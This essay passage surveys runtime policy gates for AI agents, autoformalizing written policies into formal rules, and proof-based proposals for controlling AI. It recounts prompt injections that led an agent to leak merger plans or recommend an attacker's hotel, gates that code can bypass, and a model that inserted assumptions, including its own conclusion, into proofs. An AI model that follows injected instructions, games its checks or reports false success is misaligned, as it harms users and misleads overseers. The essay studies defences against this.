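The formal rule is stricter than the sentence in one respect. FORGE treats whatever a language model writes as dependent on every message in its input, since nobody can tell which ones the model used. Once the agent has read both files, FORGE would block even a thank-you note to the supplier. The formal rule is looser in another respect, because Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. A confidential file that nobody has marked therefore counts as harmless, as in Tether. Neither the sentence nor the formal rule covers an agent that attaches the wrong file by mistake, with no untrusted text involved. STPA would treat that mistake as another way for the same loss to happen, and preventing it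 requires a separate rule.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the policy on an agent based on the small model GPT-4.1-mini. The document contained a fake system update stating that the company's security chief had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside auditor. With only a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it tried to send them six times over five trials, and FORGE blocked every attempt. The agent also completed all five harmless tasks, although the average time per task rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because it kept working after refusals. Five trials without a leak are compatible with a leak rate as high as 45 percent, so the test is weak evidence. The logic of the rule is a better reason for confidence, and it holds if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and the graph is correct.

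Like most gates on AI agents' tool calls, FORGE is software. It wraps the functions the agent's program uses to call tools and send web requests, so code that opens a network connection another way bypasses it.

### What the predicates can refer to

Policy languages differ in how much of an agent's run their predicates can use. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, write rules for a medical-records agent in Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon. Cedar evaluates one request at a time and does not store earlier ones, so the surrounding program has to supply any history that a rule needs. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, use short Python checks on an airline's customer-service agent. These compare a proposed call with the airline's current database, for example to see whether the customer's fare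 allows a cancellation.

In the comparison by Palumbo and colleagues, a system called Progent restricts individual tool calls and AgentSpec can constrain a sequence of them, but neither tracks which events influenced others. CaMeL instead separates the plan from the data. It draws up the plan before carrying it out, so text the agent reads along the way can supply values but not new steps.

FORGE's graph can also express rules about the order of work. In one demonstration, a coding agent may publish its changes only if every edit has since passed a security scan. A scan run before an edit doesn't count, because the graph shows that it could not have covered the new code. The rule still relies on the scanner to find the flaws. Like any monitor that checks one run at a time, FORGE cannot determine whether a different secret would have changed the agent's message.

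A finer-grained policy can let an agent do more useful work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies, both running in FORGE. One comes from FIDES, a system that labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and forbids every consequential action while the agent has untrusted text in its context. The other, which they call a provenance policy, checks where each part of an action came from. Under this policy, an agent that has read an untrusted web page may still send an email if the user asked for one and the address came from the user or a trusted list.

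Such rules need care. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the request doesn't name the file, so the policy identifies it from the listing the agent has read. This rule alone would let the agent delete a second file, because a new listing after the first deletion would have a different largest file. Another rule therefore blocks the deletion if any listing in the agent's context has a different largest file.

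The comparison used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the results of tool calls. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and attempted 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks with attacks, five times each. In every condition shown here, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which helps the model ignore injected instructions.

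| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the FIDES policy, with about the same protection. The choice between the provenance policy and the simple list of tools is less clear. The provenance policy stopped more attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by another 11 percentage points. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a successful attack would be very damaging, especially since the list can't stop an attack that needs only permitted tools. All these figures come from one of the benchmark's standard attacks, so they don't show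 how well the policies would work against an attacker who had studied them.

### How much meaning translation loses

Companies already have long written policies, and language models can translate them into formal rules much faster than people can. A computer can check that the rules are valid code, but not that they mean the same as the original policy.

Mathematics is a good test because its statements are unusually precise. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean, the language that Tether's policies use. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and try out its code, produced code that compiled for 87.2 percent of the statements. Two language models serving as judges accepted the translations of only 57.7 percent of the statements as faithful. The judges were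 somewhat too strict, since human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and confirmed 54 as errors. Allowing for both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, the agent probably translated about 61 percent of the statements faithfully.

One of the statements says that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks right but is false, because Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. A company's policy could fail in the same way if a database field called "approved" records something other than what managers mean by the word.

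Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of its code that compiled by 49 percentage points on average, but translations that the judges rejected accounted for 22 of those points. The messages show whether the code is valid, so the agent learns to repair the code without necessarily keeping its meaning.

Newer models do better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94 and 96 percent of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83 percent from each. Two other models, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself, reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only four to translation errors and most of the rest to errors by the judge. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the earlier agent's 57.7 percent is clearly not a fixed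 limit for language models.

A judge's rejections also become harder to interpret as the translators improve. Let $e$ be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, $f$ the share of good ones that the judge rejects, and $m$ the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of correct translations and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. If 30 percent of the translations are wrong, 79 percent of the ones it rejects are actually wrong. If only 1 percent are wrong, that share falls to 8 percent. As the translator improves, the judge must therefore become more accurate for its rejections to stay as reliable.

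Legal rules resemble company policies more than mathematics does. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested the translation of 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas into logic. A language model translated each rule into a formula, translated the formula back into English without access to the original rule, and then translated that English into a second formula. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, they were equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules at the first attempt. When a model identified the faulty step and redid it, this rose to between 79 and 95 percent.

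A match between the two formulas doesn't prove that the translation is right. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. A separate language model compared the original rules with the English versions. It classified 16 percent of the English versions with matching formulas as contradicting or unrelated to the original, against 29 percent of the others. The test is useful for deciding which rules a person should check first, but not for approving a rule. These percentages are rough because the comparison model was not specialised in legal language. The rules that repair failed to fix often had exceptions, nested conditions, or limits that depended on something else, all of which are common in company policies.

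Palumbo and colleagues break a written policy into numbered requirements before translating it into formal rules. They then check that every requirement has at least one formal rule (coverage) and that every formal rule matches the requirement it cites (faithfulness). They check faithfulness by back-translation, in which a model that sees only the formal rule and its number describes the rule in English, and the pipeline compares that description with the requirement. The pipeline also compares the formal policy's decisions on recorded runs with those of a language model judge that has read the original text. It revises the formal policy until the two agree or the disagreement turns out to be the judge's mistake.

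They translated an airline's customer-service policy in this way five times. All five translations agreed with the judge on every recorded decision, but their results differed in 15 new test runs. The agent succeeded in all 15 runs with two of the translations, and in 14, 13 and 10 with the other three. It also succeeded in all 15 with a human-written policy.

Seven of the eight failures were in one task, where the gate blocked a cancellation that the airline allows. Under the original policy, a customer can cancel if they meet any one of several conditions, such as having booked within the last 24 hours or having insurance that covers their reason for cancelling. The main mistake in the gate's policy was to require a reason covered by insurance for every cancellation. The recorded runs contained only three attempts to cancel, all of them forbidden, so a policy that refused every cancellation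 would also have matched the judge's decisions. The tests needed some permitted cancellations. PocketFlow's empty rule passed its quality checks for a similar reason.

A model might also distort a translation to make its own task easier. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* by having GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and solve them. When the models did both in one step, the study found no systematic distortion, and the models usually preferred reporting failure to distorting the translation. When they translated first and proved the conclusion in a separate step, GPT-5 added its own assumptions at the proof step in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of those it assumed the conclusion itself. Comparing the two steps exposed these additions, but such a comparison cannot detect errors in the original translation, where most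 of DeepSeek-R1's errors occurred. A company that lets a model draft its policy should therefore have people check the draft against the original text, and keep the agreed version where the agent cannot change it.

### When gates help and when they get in the way

A gate can make an agent more successful by preventing mistakes that would ruin the task. Reddy and colleagues studied this in a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's written policy forbids it. In 78 percent of failures by an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. For example, the agent might cancel a ticket that the customer had no right to cancel and then report success.

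Four gates raised the agent's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent over 250 runs. A repetition with 750 runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. Most of the improvement in the original test was in tasks where a gate blocked an action. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent, and nearly all of that improvement came from one gate, which checks whether a customer may cancel. All 161 of that gate's blocks were correct, but only 5 percent of another gate's were, so developers need to audit each gate separately. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but nobody has repeated that test and the true gain may be close to zero.

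Palumbo and colleagues found a smaller gain on the same airline benchmark with three stronger models, whose average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. Where FORGE blocked at least one action, success rose from 38.6 to 69.7 percent, and elsewhere it stayed at 84.8 percent. In a simulated shop, success rose only from 86.3 to 87.4 percent. Reddy and colleagues also found little benefit in the shop, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests, so a gate often just repeats their checks.

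On AgentDojo, by contrast, the provenance policy reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. The difference probably depends on what the agent can do after a refusal. In the airline tasks, it can usually still serve the customer in a permitted way, and it succeeded in 52 of the 68 runs where FORGE blocked an action. On AgentDojo, the blocked action was often part of what the user had asked for, and only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs with a refusal succeeded.

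The medical-records policy of Mondl and colleagues shows how a high block rate can mislead. Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 draft a policy, expanded it to 88 rules with STPA, and programmed 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues later had a language model translate the policy into Cedar. Standard software checked the result for invalid code and contradictions, and another model checked its meaning. Mondl and colleagues then applied the Cedar rules to recordings of earlier runs. Even on ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

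Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to wider coverage of the written policy. They may be right, but a gate that refused every change would have scored at least as well. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to get confirmation before it changes a record. A live agent might have done both after one refusal. Because the study used recordings, it cannot show whether an agent could do any useful work under these rules. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way too often.

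### Counting violations and measuring harm

A report of zero violations covers only the rules that somebody formalised. With the 23 hand-written rules, Hong and colleagues counted no violations in 300 ordinary runs. The Cedar rules, which cover more of the same policy, would have blocked 167 of those runs. The airline's written policy allows its agent only one tool call at a time, but neither the benchmark nor FORGE checks this. Agents under FORGE broke the rule in 34 percent of the turns in which they used tools.

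A formalised rule can also be weaker than the written one. The airline's agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. FORGE's version accepts a confirmation from any earlier point in the conversation, even if it concerned another booking. A customer who agreed to one change could therefore have a second booking changed without being asked, and the record would show no violation.

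Some violations, however, do no harm. In one experiment by Palumbo and colleagues, a group of agents looked up public drug information 40 times without the required approval. FORGE prevented these violations, but the agents' answers were correct in all 15 trials with or without it. A test therefore has to record violations and harm separately.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule broken** | Agents read public drug labels without approval | An agent sends secret merger plans to an attacker |
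| **Rule obeyed** | An agent emails the summary that the user asked for | An agent recommends a hotel because an attacker told it to |

In AgentDojo's hotel case, an attacker's hidden text gets the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. Making that recommendation requires no tool call, so FORGE has nothing to check. If blocked attempts don't count as successes, this case accounts for all ten attacks that succeeded against the provenance policy in 4,745 runs.

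Benchmarks often miss policy violations. In 17 runs in the simulated shop, agents without FORGE looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the shop's policy forbids. The benchmark gave 13 of those runs full marks because the final database was correct.

Reddy and colleagues list what a benchmark needs to measure the violations their gates prevent. Tool calls must be machine-readable, and the tools must carry out forbidden requests without reporting an error. A program must be able to check the rules against the current data. The score must depend on the final state of that data, and the tasks must actually lead agents to break the rules.

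To measure harm, a benchmark would also need an outcome that doesn't depend on the gate's rules, such as the money a customer loses or the level of a drug in a simulated patient's blood. Some tasks would have to offer harmful actions that the policy permits. Simulated people, such as nurses, would have to act on what the agent tells them, even when it is false. The score would have to include the harm done by refusals, and the attackers would have to know the policy. Such a benchmark could estimate

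$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no violation}),$$

the share of compliant runs that end in harm. This is the specification gap as it affects a particular system on particular tasks. Developers would have to measure it again for each new model, and they would need very many runs. If 1,000 compliant runs caused no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 30 harmful runs a day for an agent that handles 10,000 requests.

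## Requiring a proof of safety before an action

Some researchers would make the AI system prove that an action is safe before taking it, and the gate would then only have to check the proof. The proof would replace estimates, based on test runs, of how often permitted actions cause harm.

### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a mathematical proof that it obeys a stated rule. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) traces the idea to his 1998 thesis. Early uses involved modest rules such as type safety, which stops a program from, for example, treating an ordinary number as a memory address. The computer that receives the program doesn't have to rely on whoever wrote it. It works out from the program's text which statement must be true for the program to obey the rule, then checks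 that the proof establishes exactly that statement. If any step fails, it doesn't run the program.

Suppose the AI system sends the infusion pump a small program at midnight instead of a single command. Every hour for 24 hours, the program reads the patient's pain score $p$, a whole number from 0 to 10, and sets the rate to $p$ or 4 mL per hour, whichever is lower. The program must keep the day's total at or below 100 mL. With $V_i$ for the volume delivered after $i$ hours, the attached proof claims that $V_i \le 4i$ and has three steps:

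1. At midnight $V_0 = 0$, so the claim holds.
2. If $V_i \le 4i$, then $V_{i+1} = V_i + \min(p,4) \le 4i + 4 = 4(i+1)$, so the claim still holds an hour later.
3. After 24 hours, $V_{24} \le 96 \le 100$.

The checker needs to check only these three lines, although the patient's scores could follow about $10^{25}$ different sequences. The gate in the ion-trap laboratory handled programs of this kind poorly because its simulator followed a single branch. If the AI system raised the cap from 4 to 5, the last step would become the false statement that 120 is at most 100, and the checker would reject it. If somebody altered the program on its way to the pump, the pump would run it only if the proof was still valid for the altered version, which would then also obey the rule.

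Finding a proof can be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is written in 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, while the trusted part stays about as small as Anderson wanted. The pump's safety still depends on the correctness of the rule, the axioms and the code that turns a program into a statement to prove.

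A proof is useful when the gate can't work out an action's consequences in time. For a single command it adds nothing, because the gate can do the calculation itself.

### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use this method to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Their central device is the provable contract, which is secure hardware that checks a physical action against a formal specification before the action happens. It acts as a reference monitor for machines such as drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips. It might require a proof, a digital signature, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

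A provable meta-contract controls who may create or change the other contracts. It could define a voting procedure for updates, as the flexHEG proposal does by requiring signatures from several governments, or require every contract to obey local law. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that, at the highest level, a meta-contract might encode basic human values. A voting procedure is easy to write as a predicate, but nobody has written human values that way, and Tegmark and Omohundro don't explain how to.

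One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a deadly virus, orders the parts from a laboratory, and releases the virus from drones. Contracts would block the plan at several points. The design software would produce only designs proven safe for humans, AI chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI systems could write the programs and proofs, but not the program that checks the proofs.

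Tegmark and Omohundro expect the most powerful programs in use to be ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. Other AI tools would produce this code by extracting what a network had learned. This conversion is the least certain part of the plan. The network also has to be trained first, which means running an unproven network on hardware meant to run only proven programs. The training software would need a proof that it confines the network completely.

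Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors and proofs of tamper detection as open research challenges for the hardware. A device can erase its secret keys when it detects an intruder, but an attacker can then disable the device by deliberately triggering the erasure.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that this is the only path to controllable AGI partly on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem holds that if a statement is true in every situation a set of axioms allows (every model of the axioms), it can be proved from them. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AGI may find. The inference is valid for situations that the axioms allow, but many of these may never occur. For example, an infusion pump may be safe because a nurse always checks the bag. If the axioms don't include this check, they allow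 a situation with the wrong bag, so the pump can't be proved safe. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. A missing proof is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the real system has a flaw.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a program's outputs doesn't cover what those outputs do to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, address this by adding a model of the world. The 17 co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their framework has three parts:

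- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The certificate may prove that a violation is impossible or give an upper bound on its probability. Ideally, public deliberation would determine how much risk is acceptable.

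The drug in the infusion pump shows how the parts fit together. With 1 mg of the drug per mL, the blood level rises towards $r/k$ mg per litre, where $r$ is the rate in mL per hour and $k$ the clearance in litres per hour. Let the specification be that the level never exceeds 2 mg per litre. Doctors don't know this patient's clearance, but believe that it is between 2 and 5. The verifier must then establish that

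$$\frac{r}{k} \le 2 \quad \text{for every } k \text{ from 2 to 5},$$

which holds only if $r$ is at most 4. If the doctors knew that $k$ was 5, the pump could safely run at 10 mL per hour. Requiring the proof to cover a whole range is one way to handle uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities. The price is a lower dose, and the guarantee lapses if the patient's kidneys fail and $k$ drops to 1.

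Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would only have to list what a nurse might do, not predict what the nurse will do, and the verifier would check every possibility. A narrow list may leave out what the nurse actually does. But if the list includes giving any amount of the drug by hand, the verifier will reject every plan for the pump.

They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The pump examples here are illustrations.

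| Level | World model | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | An AI system trained on old patient records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A neural network that predicts blood levels |
| 2 | Causal models generated by machine learning and tested against human-made ones | Equations inferred from patient data and compared with published ones |
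| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | The clearance equation, with a range that pharmacologists approved |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Nobody has one for a patient |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The gate never approves more than 10 mL per hour" |

A specification can reach level 5, the top of the scale, by leaving out the patient, as the pump's hourly limit does. A specification about the patient's blood needs a model of the human body, and the best available one is probably level 3.

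Specifications can be ranked on a similar scale, from none (level 0) to one that encodes everything people might want in every context (level 7). Hand-written rules for limited properties, like the pump's, are at level 3. At level 4, a logical formula uses neural networks to recognise human concepts such as "injury", so a proof about the formula inherits the networks' mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and give three answers. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has approved for $n$ steps will meet the specification with probability at least

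$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This is correct, but the bound weakens quickly as plans get longer. With a 0.1 percent chance of error per minute, it guarantees only a 24 percent probability that a 24-hour plan is safe. Guaranteeing 99.9 percent would require a chance of error below one in a million per minute. Somebody also has to justify $\epsilon$ for situations nobody has seen yet, and a system that searches for high-scoring plans may favor plans for which the model is wrong.

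Their second answer is that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible. But a verifier has to exclude every route to harm in advance, which takes a much more complete model than an attacker needs, since the attacker has to understand only one route and can correct the plan along the way.

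Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, since people can then dispute it, but the assumptions may still be false.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple took these ideas to ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the flexHEG work, as the first director of the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs before anyone uses them.

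In late 2025 ARIA halted a competition for a team that would have trained specialised AI systems for the programme. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway, and that the competition would probably have ended without a winner. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications but let the first-phase projects finish, including one on the supply of medicines.

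Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the revised plan from May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, by December 2026 the programme was putting £22 million into eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. In September, ARIA also opened a rolling call for a few more projects.

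None of this shows that gatekeepers don't work, but the programme will produce less evidence about whether they do because ARIA cancelled the larger tests on physical systems. The programme's new focus is also the area where the approach faces the fewest objections, since a verifier can check a program's complete code but has no complete description of a patient to check.

### Dickson's objections

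In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification can deliver far less than Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple and their colleagues promised in their proposals, because a proof is about symbols and the threats that matter most happen in the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification to look for errors in the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but that gave no assurance against a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis he cites attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50 to about 40 percent.

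He considers synthetic DNA a much harder case. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need data about the body's starting state. A map of about a millionth of a human brain, made by researchers at Google, took up 1.4 petabytes, which suggests that a whole brain would need more than a billion terabytes.

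Dickson is too strict in treating simulation as the only way to get a proof, since the proof about the pump covered $10^{25}$ cases without simulating any. But that proof worked because a simple inequality captured everything relevant about the program. Biologists know of no similar inequality that separates harmless viruses from dangerous ones.

He also objects that a customer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. A DNA synthesiser might have a hidden part that the proof doesn't cover, so inspectors would have to examine the hardware repeatedly. Attestation helps with the code on a chip but not with the valves and wiring around it. Ammann also counts this among the unsolved problems, and writes that people need good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question.

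A commenter on the debate supplied what may be the strongest objection. Proving that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions is feasible, because the proof is only about the program. The commenter asked how anyone could specify that a program never sends a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Write $P(x)$ for the messages that the program sends when it receives input $x$, $A$ for the set of allowed messages, and $W$ for the servers that they might reach. The two tasks are

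$$\forall x:\; P(x) \in A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall x \;\, \forall w \in W:\; w \text{ survives } P(x).$$

The second statement depends on the code of every server in $W$, including bugs that nobody has found, and the prover doesn't have that code. If $W$ included every possible server, only a program that sends nothing would pass, because for any message there is some possible server that crashes on receiving it.

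Synthetic DNA poses the same problem, with the human body in place of the server. A sequence that looks ordinary may still interact with a cell in a way that no biologist has described. The server's owner could at least disclose the exact code it runs, but no one has an equally exact description of the human body.

### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro answered that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This answers the server puzzle well. If the owner proves that the server survives every possible message, nobody has to prove anything about the programs that send it messages. The proof of the seL4 kernel already works this way, covering anything a user program might do. Until owners replace their old servers, the old bugs remain, and Omohundro himself expects a dangerous transition. The answer doesn't carry over to biology,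 because nobody can redesign the immune system to withstand every virus.

He also argued that physics supplies the formal models that Dickson found missing. Known laws describe everything in ordinary life very accurately, and engineers have equations for bearings, springs and circuits. To critics who replied that nobody can calculate the behaviour of a complex object from those laws, he pointed out that a proof can skip the calculation. His example was a weight on a spring. With $m$ for its mass, $v$ for its speed, $x$ for its distance from rest and $k$ for the stiffness of the spring, the energy

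$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

stays constant if there is no friction or outside force, so $|x|$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from rest, however long anyone waits.

The example is sound, but it depends on a conserved quantity that limits the thing people care about. Nobody has found such a quantity for whether a molecule is poisonous or a message misleads its reader. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. A smaller worry is that the current laws of physics may be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a safety proof would survive the next revision of physics. Dalrymple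 and colleagues propose requiring the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate.

A more practical danger is an attack below the level the model describes. Omohundro brought up Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that electrical interference changes the cells next to them. A proof that treats memory as perfect ones and zeros doesn't cover this. He wants to extend the models downwards to include such effects, which is reasonable for those that researchers have already discovered.

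Omohundro noted that bridges built to precise engineering rules stand for many decades, and proposed that AI designers prove they have followed such rules. A critic objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to fall could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses.

Omohundro's most persuasive reply was that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure, not to use proofs to decide which DNA is harmful. A synthesiser could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a public authority, and a committee of biologists would decide what to sign. A gate can check a signature exactly, so it could keep a terrorist from making smallpox on a machine that today might make it for anyone, even if no one ever defines "harmful" mathematically.

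The claim defended here is narrower than those in the 2023 paper, which described design software that works only with a proof that its products are safe for humans, and raised the possibility of an AGI that provably never lies. Dickson's objections succeed against those broader claims but are much weaker against the synthesiser that checks signatures. The remaining risks there are that the committee makes a mistake, or that someone steals a key, physically attacks the machine or uses another one without the check.

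### Where they still disagree

Dickson accepts that formal verification makes software more reliable, and Omohundro accepts that nobody can currently compute whether a DNA sequence is dangerous. They disagree about whether such computations will become possible soon enough to matter. Omohundro expects AI to translate most scientific and engineering knowledge into formal models. Dickson replies that human experts have already put enormous effort into modelling biology, and that adding AI systems of roughly human ability may not be enough. He thinks only a superhuman system would help decisively, and that by then it would be too late. Neither forecast has much evidence, but the burden of proof is on those who would rely on the models before they exist.

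They also disagree about partial specifications, which cover only some routes to harm. Dickson thinks that for the gravest threats only a guarantee close to 100 percent is interesting, because a single failure could be catastrophic. Omohundro considers every unproven part a potential weakness, but he would still begin with the parts that people can specify now.

A partial specification achieves little if attackers can easily get around it, so it is worth most at bottlenecks. There it can be useful without a model of the whole world. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its published sequence has to obtain the DNA somewhere, so a check on every synthesiser would obstruct all such plans. An unverified chatbot is not a bottleneck of this kind, because a user it refuses can turn to another one.

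### What cheaper proofs change

Machines have become much better at finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that one AI system proved 56.5 percent of a set of Metamath theorems in 2020, and that another reached 82.6 percent in 2022. In April 2026, Kim and colleagues cited earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 proved only 10 to 15 percent of logic problems when they also had to translate them. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and when these models translated a problem and looked for a proof in one step, between 87 and 99 percent of their output passed Lean's checks. This range isn't directly comparable with the earlier 10 to 15 percent, because output stating that no proof was found can also pass. But language models also wrote the proofs for PocketFlow and Tether, and similar work on seL4 took people years.

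This helps Omohundro's argument most where engineers can rebuild the system. If proofs cost little, the owner of an old server can afford to replace it with a verified one and verify it again after each update. Larger programs also become candidates for verification, and ARIA is now testing this.

When proofs take less work, the specification becomes a larger share of the total. A project might need 20 person-years for its proof and one for its specification. If AI cut the proof work to a hundredth, the total would fall from 21 person-years to 1.2, and the specification would account for 83 percent of it. Ammann expects that people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine both.

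Better provers don't remove errors in what the symbols mean. In one problem Kim and colleagues used, the question was about a design by Max, meaning one he made. DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores, a change it noted in its reasoning, and gave the wrong answer with a proof that Lean accepted. A second language model checking for such errors missed this one.

A prover can still help people test a specification if they use it to check the right property. For example, a good prover would disprove the claim that the pump's calendar-day limit keeps every 24-hour total below 100 mL, and would give the 200 mL infusion around midnight as a counterexample. It could not detect by itself that the hospital forgot to account for the drug's strength, because no term in the specification refers to it.
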